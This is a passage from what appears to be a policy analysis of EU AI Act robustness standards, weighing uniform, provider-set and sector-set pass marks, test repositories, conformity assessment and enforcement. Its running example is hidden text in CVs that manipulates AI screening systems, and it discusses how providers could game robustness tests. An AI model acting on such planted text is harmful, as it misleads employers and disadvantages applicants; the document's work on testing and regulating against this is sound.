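The main argument for a single pass mark is that anyone can check whether a system meets it. Suppose the standard allowed hidden text to change the result in at most 5 per cent of test documents, and also specified the test. An employer could then compare two CV screeners, and an authority could repeat the test. A company of ten people would not need a specialist to defend a limit of its own, and nobody could relax the limit after a bad result.

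Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) write in *European AI Standards* that they prefer standards that set an outcome and leave the method open, because rules that prescribe a technique often hold back innovation. They add that the committees would need more technical experts to write such standards. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel works there, so both would benefit from limits that every provider has to measure its systems against.

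Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work. They write about accuracy, but much of their argument also applies to robustness against attacks. One maker of a skin cancer app advertised 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well, so the figure means little without a suitable metric. The same software would also need different pass marks for different uses. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients has to beat the dermatologist, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor can be useful with a lower score.

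A committee could say that its figure is only a minimum and that providers must do better where the risk is higher. This would keep the worst products off the market, but many companies would probably treat the minimum as the target. The figure would also get easier or harder to meet as attacks change, but the standard would stay the same until its next revision.

A fixed pass mark also encourages providers to optimise for the test. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the AI Act treats a system that meets the specification as compliant, regardless of how the adjustments affected the rest of the system. For example, a CV screener could pass a hidden-text test by ignoring all small type, but it would then miss the publication lists that many academics format that way.

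### A figure from each provider

Providers know their product, its users and its likely attackers better than any committee does, and they can tighten a limit in the week a new attack appears. The wording of the Act also supports letting providers set the limit, because what is "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standards to leave limits to providers. In their view, European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates. They want providers to document how they chose, balanced and measured their metrics, because nobody can judge a limit without knowing those choices.

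A provider's justification is easiest to judge when it compares the system with whatever it replaces. A recruiter reading a printed CV cannot see white text, so hidden text never affects the recruiter's decision. A provider that lets one attack in twenty succeed would have to explain why an employer should accept a weakness that a human reader doesn't have. It might answer that a recruiter reads every CV anyway and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first. An authority can check this claim.

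Without such a comparison, a provider's figure is of little use to anyone else. Two companies could set very different limits and both follow the standard, as they can under EN ISO 14971.

A provider can also get a good result by repeating the test. Suppose a screener fails in exactly 5 per cent of cases, and the provider has promised to pass it only if it fails at most 38 of 1,000 trials. The screener has about a 4 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the provider tests it a dozen times, drawing new items each time, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 40 per cent.

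### A figure for each sector

Roberta Tamponi, Carina Prunkl, Thomas Bäck and Anna Kononova make the fullest case for sector standards in *Lost in Vagueness*. They start from the usual idea that a robust system keeps performing well when its input changes. This idea has little practical use until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

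The aspect of performance that a robustness test should measure depends on which errors do the most damage. A video filter for children should block every harmful film, even if it also blocks some harmless ones, so its test should count the harmful films that get through after a disturbance. A system that looks for shoplifters may raise false alarms as long as it misses few thieves, so its test should count the thieves it misses.

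The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not. Blur and bad weather affect photographs, while typing errors and changes of style affect text. Different types of model also react differently to the same change, and some training techniques that improve accuracy can make certain models easier to attack.

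Tamponi and her co-authors illustrate the point with two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a network that recognises kidney cancer in tissue samples, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the network told the groups apart before and after the change, but a good result in one test is not evidence of a good result in the other.

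The example is weaker than it looks because it shows which tests two research teams chose, not which tests the two products need. The kidney cancer network also has to cope with samples from other hospitals, and somebody could alter a chest X-ray to deceive an insurer. A sector standard for medical imaging would probably require both tests.

Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers:

- General standards fix the terms and principles for all AI systems.
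- Standards for each field list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and remedies, and guide the choice of tests.
- A repository, which the European standards bodies would maintain, collects good practice, benchmarks and test environments, and providers can suggest new methods for it.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Commission's first standardisation request, from 2023, already called for specifications for particular uses where relevant. In a report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead called for a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, but it also wanted the general requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

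Their argument is stronger on tests than on pass marks, because they want tolerance to shrink as the risk grows but don't propose any values. A committee writing a standard for recruitment software would still have to choose one. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, go further and propose that sector profiles set the thresholds and acceptance criteria on top of general process standards.

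Someone would have to write standards for individual uses of AI. Machinery has standards for individual types of machine because committees have worked on them for decades, but recruitment and credit scoring have no comparable history. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), the request to JTC 21 had until then covered only horizontal standards. The paper also notes that small firms, charities and universities struggle to take part in standards work for long, and every additional committee would stretch them further.

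| | One figure for all | A figure from each provider | A figure for each sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing products | Easy if the test is fixed too | Barely possible | Easy within a sector |
| Gaming | Providers optimise for the test | Providers choose a lenient limit or repeat the test | Providers optimise for the test or claim a milder sector |
| Small firms | Little to justify, but perhaps hard to meet | Each firm must justify its own limit | Little to justify, but also little say in the drafting |
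| Ageing | Fixed until the next revision | Providers can update at any time but may not want to | Every sector's standard needs revising |
| Legal certainty | High | Low until an authority has accepted the limit | High, but probably not before the duties begin |

Pass marks set for each sector are the best option in the long run, because they can be checked and take some account of how the system is used. For December 2027, pass marks set by providers are the only realistic option in most fields. The general standard could still remove their worst faults by specifying the test and requiring providers to register the pass mark before they see any results, and to state both the test and the pass mark in the instructions for use.

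### A repository that keeps changing

A repository can stay up to date only if its content changes after the Commission has cited the standard that refers to it. A European standard can refer to another document by a dated reference, which means one particular edition regardless of later changes, or by an undated reference, which means the latest edition, whatever it contains.

If a standard made an undated reference to a test repository, the maintainers could add a test that the Commission had never assessed, and a CV screener that failed it would immediately lose its presumption of conformity. The *James Elliott* judgment relied on the Commission's supervision and publication, so a repository that changed the law without them would be open to challenge. The *Malamud* judgment suggests that the public would also have a right to read each version.

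A dated reference avoids this problem but becomes outdated. The Commission would have to cite every update, and it took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. The standards bodies could limit the delay by publishing a new edition of the test list once a year, with a transition period for products already being tested.

Another solution is to keep the legal requirement fixed while the attacks change. For example, the standard could require the laboratory to include at least five attacks published in the twelve months before the test. Two laboratories might choose different attacks, though, and the Commission's reviewers don't want arbitrary choices. The laboratories could reduce this problem by drawing the attacks at random from the repository.

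Tamponi and colleagues avoid the legal question by making providers' contributions to their repository purely informative until an official update. Providers would not have to run those tests and would gain no presumption of conformity from them. In a dispute, however, an authority could still use a well-known test from the repository to argue that a provider had fallen behind the state of the art.

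### What companies, consumers and unions want

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 employees, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Many did not know what evidence an authority would accept, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which validation methods would be accepted. Financial technology firms, by contrast, feared that overly prescriptive rules would favour established institutions.

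A standard that specified the test and the limit but not the defence would address both complaints. The manufacturer would know what result to show, and no committee would dictate to the financial firms how to achieve it.

Some of the companies expected high costs. One estimate was about 100,000 euros a year for compliance staff plus 10 to 20 per cent of management's time, a lot for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. Legal technology companies reported between 200,000 and 300,000 euros a year, and a medical technology company expected certification alone to cost more than 200,000 euros. These figures cover compliance as a whole, so they don't show what a test against attacks would cost. Most of the companies that had to comply estimated that complying with a single standard would take about 12 months. Only a small fraction took part in writing the standards, and several thought the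 process favoured large corporations.

The study has a small sample and was written by people from industry. Two are from CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. The interviews took place while the duties were still due to start in August 2026. The postponement has since met the demand for more time, but the uncertainty about evidence remains.

The consumer body ANEC has asked for measurable requirements since the Commission proposed the Act. In its comments on the proposal, ANEC (2021) wanted standards to be clear, unambiguous and replicable, with objective requirements that allow objective assessment. It expected this to be particularly difficult for the uses in Annex III. It also wanted European standards to reflect European values instead of simply adopting international texts. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by ANEC and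 the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the standardisation system "ill-equipped" for the risks AI poses to consumers.

ANEC (2025) blamed the delays to the standards on technical complexity, inefficient management, a lack of understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation". It opposed the postponement, arguing that standards are voluntary and therefore not a precondition for legal duties. This argument only partly fits Article 15, because a company can start testing for hidden text without a standard but cannot know whether its result is good enough.

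ETUC, the trade union confederation, has concentrated on the standards for risk management and quality management. It commented on both drafts in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The risk management standard matters for pass marks because providers will use it to decide which risks they can accept. ETUC also objects to the removal of machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, it complains that the safeguards will not apply until replacement rules are ready. Neither ETUC nor ANEC appears to have proposed a figure for resistance to attack.

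### Who checks before sale

The Act assigns the check according to the type of system, whoever sets the pass mark.

| System | Check before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, exams and credit | The provider alone |
| Annex III, point 1: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
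| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI requirements |
| Systems that fall under both annexes | The product's procedure |

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to read the test report. ANEC criticised this in 2021, above all for consumer products such as toys, because the procedures in existing product laws were designed for mechanical or chemical risks.

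For biometric systems, a notified body examines the documentation and can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't convince it, it has to run its own. Without a set pass mark, the notified body, like the provider, would have to choose its own criterion, and two notified bodies could reach different verdicts on the same face recognition camera.

Makers of such cameras can avoid the notified body only if standards exist for all the requirements and the makers apply those standards in full. If the robustness standard is not ready by December 2027, they will all need a notified body. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part. Under the principle of justified alternatives in prEN 18282, a company that replaced a measure with its own could also claim to have applied the standard in full and so skip the outside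 check.

The European Union's amending regulation clarifies that an AI safety component in a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law allows another route. The regulation also introduces codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body is competent to assess, with separate codes for product laws, biometric uses and the underlying technology. A body with long experience of assessing lifts would therefore need to show separately that it understands neural networks.

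The Commission takes over the outside check for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, with exceptions for areas such as those that have their own sector supervisor.

### What prEN 18285 would add

The planned standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, will describe how to carry out both procedures, internal control and assessment by a notified body. The abstract in DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* describes a standard mainly for providers of high-risk systems, though others may use it voluntarily. The project began in October 2024. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* instead describes a standard mainly for organisations that develop and run certification schemes, and maps the assessment to the phases of a system's life. This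 abstract is probably the older one, because it doesn't mention the Act.

The standard can't create checking rights that the Act doesn't provide, and neither abstract mentions pass marks. It could still make self-assessment more credible. For a CV screener, it could require that different people build the defences and run the attack tests, that the provider keep the results of every run, and that the file contain enough detail for an authority to repeat the test. The iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* entry describes an earlier European document meant to identify gaps in existing assessment methods, including those for software engineering and data quality. prEN 18285 would be the place to fill them.

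### When to test again

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. If the maker of a CV screener swaps its language model without having planned to, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the new model still withstands hidden text. The provider can only find out by testing, so in practice every swap calls for a test, even if no new assessment proves necessary.

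Providers can plan changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the documentation. ANEC doubted in 2021 that such closed and predictable systems exist. The exemption is easier to defend if the plan contains a test. A provider could commit to replacing the model up to four times a year and releasing each version only if it passes the original attack test with new items. Without a fixed limit, the plan would only commit the provider to being careful.

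A new attack is harder to deal with because the product itself has not changed. If researchers publish an attack in 2029 that fools most CV screeners, and no provider has modified its system, none needs a new conformity assessment. The systems must still be resilient throughout their lifecycle, and providers must monitor them after sale and correct any that no longer comply. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could specify how soon providers should test against a newly published attack. The EU's certification scheme for IT products has stricter rules on new vulnerabilities than the Act has for providers that assess themselves.

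The rules may discourage repairs. If the provider retrains its model to resist the new attack, the change could count as a substantial modification and lead to a new assessment, whereas a provider that does nothing faces no consequences until somebody complains. Providers of screeners sold before December 2027 have a further reason to avoid changing them, since a significant change of design would end their exemption from Article 15. The Commission could remove this disincentive by stating in guidance that repairs against attacks do not end the exemption.

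### How an authority can rebut the presumption

A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, can demand a provider's documentation and data sets. It can obtain source code only if other tests and audits have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise a technical test if the documents don't show whether a system discriminates.

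The simplest way for an authority to defeat the presumption of conformity is to show that it never applied, either because the provider skipped part of the standard or because Annex Z lists the weakness as uncovered. If the provider followed the standard correctly, the authority has to show that the system still fails Article 15.

The result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard allows hidden text to succeed in at most 5 per cent of cases. As with the crossing camera, a provider that must prove compliance with 95 per cent confidence can have no more than 38 failures in 1,000 trials. An authority that must prove non-compliance with the same confidence needs at least 63. A result from 39 to 62 proves neither, so the side with the burden of proof loses. If a screener's true failure rate were 6 per cent, the authority would reach 63 failures in little more than a third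 of such tests. With 5,000 CVs it would prove non-compliance about nine times in ten, so an authority needs a larger test than the provider's. The standard could also resolve this by stating which result of a repeat test counts as a failure.

If the authority finds a breach, it can require corrections or take the product off the market, and it must tell the other member states whether the cause lies in the harmonised standard. Those states and the Commission have three months to object. If the Commission later agrees that the standard is at fault, it starts the formal objection procedure against it, so one national test could change the rules for every provider in Europe.

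Under Article 82, the authority can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A provider whose screener passed every test could therefore still have to fix it if someone found a new way to trick it.

All this assumes that someone inspects the systems. ANEC wanted authorities to have enough money and technical staff, and suggested mandatory inspection fees like those in food safety law. For a self-assessed CV screener, the authority's inspection may be the first time anyone outside the company repeats the test.
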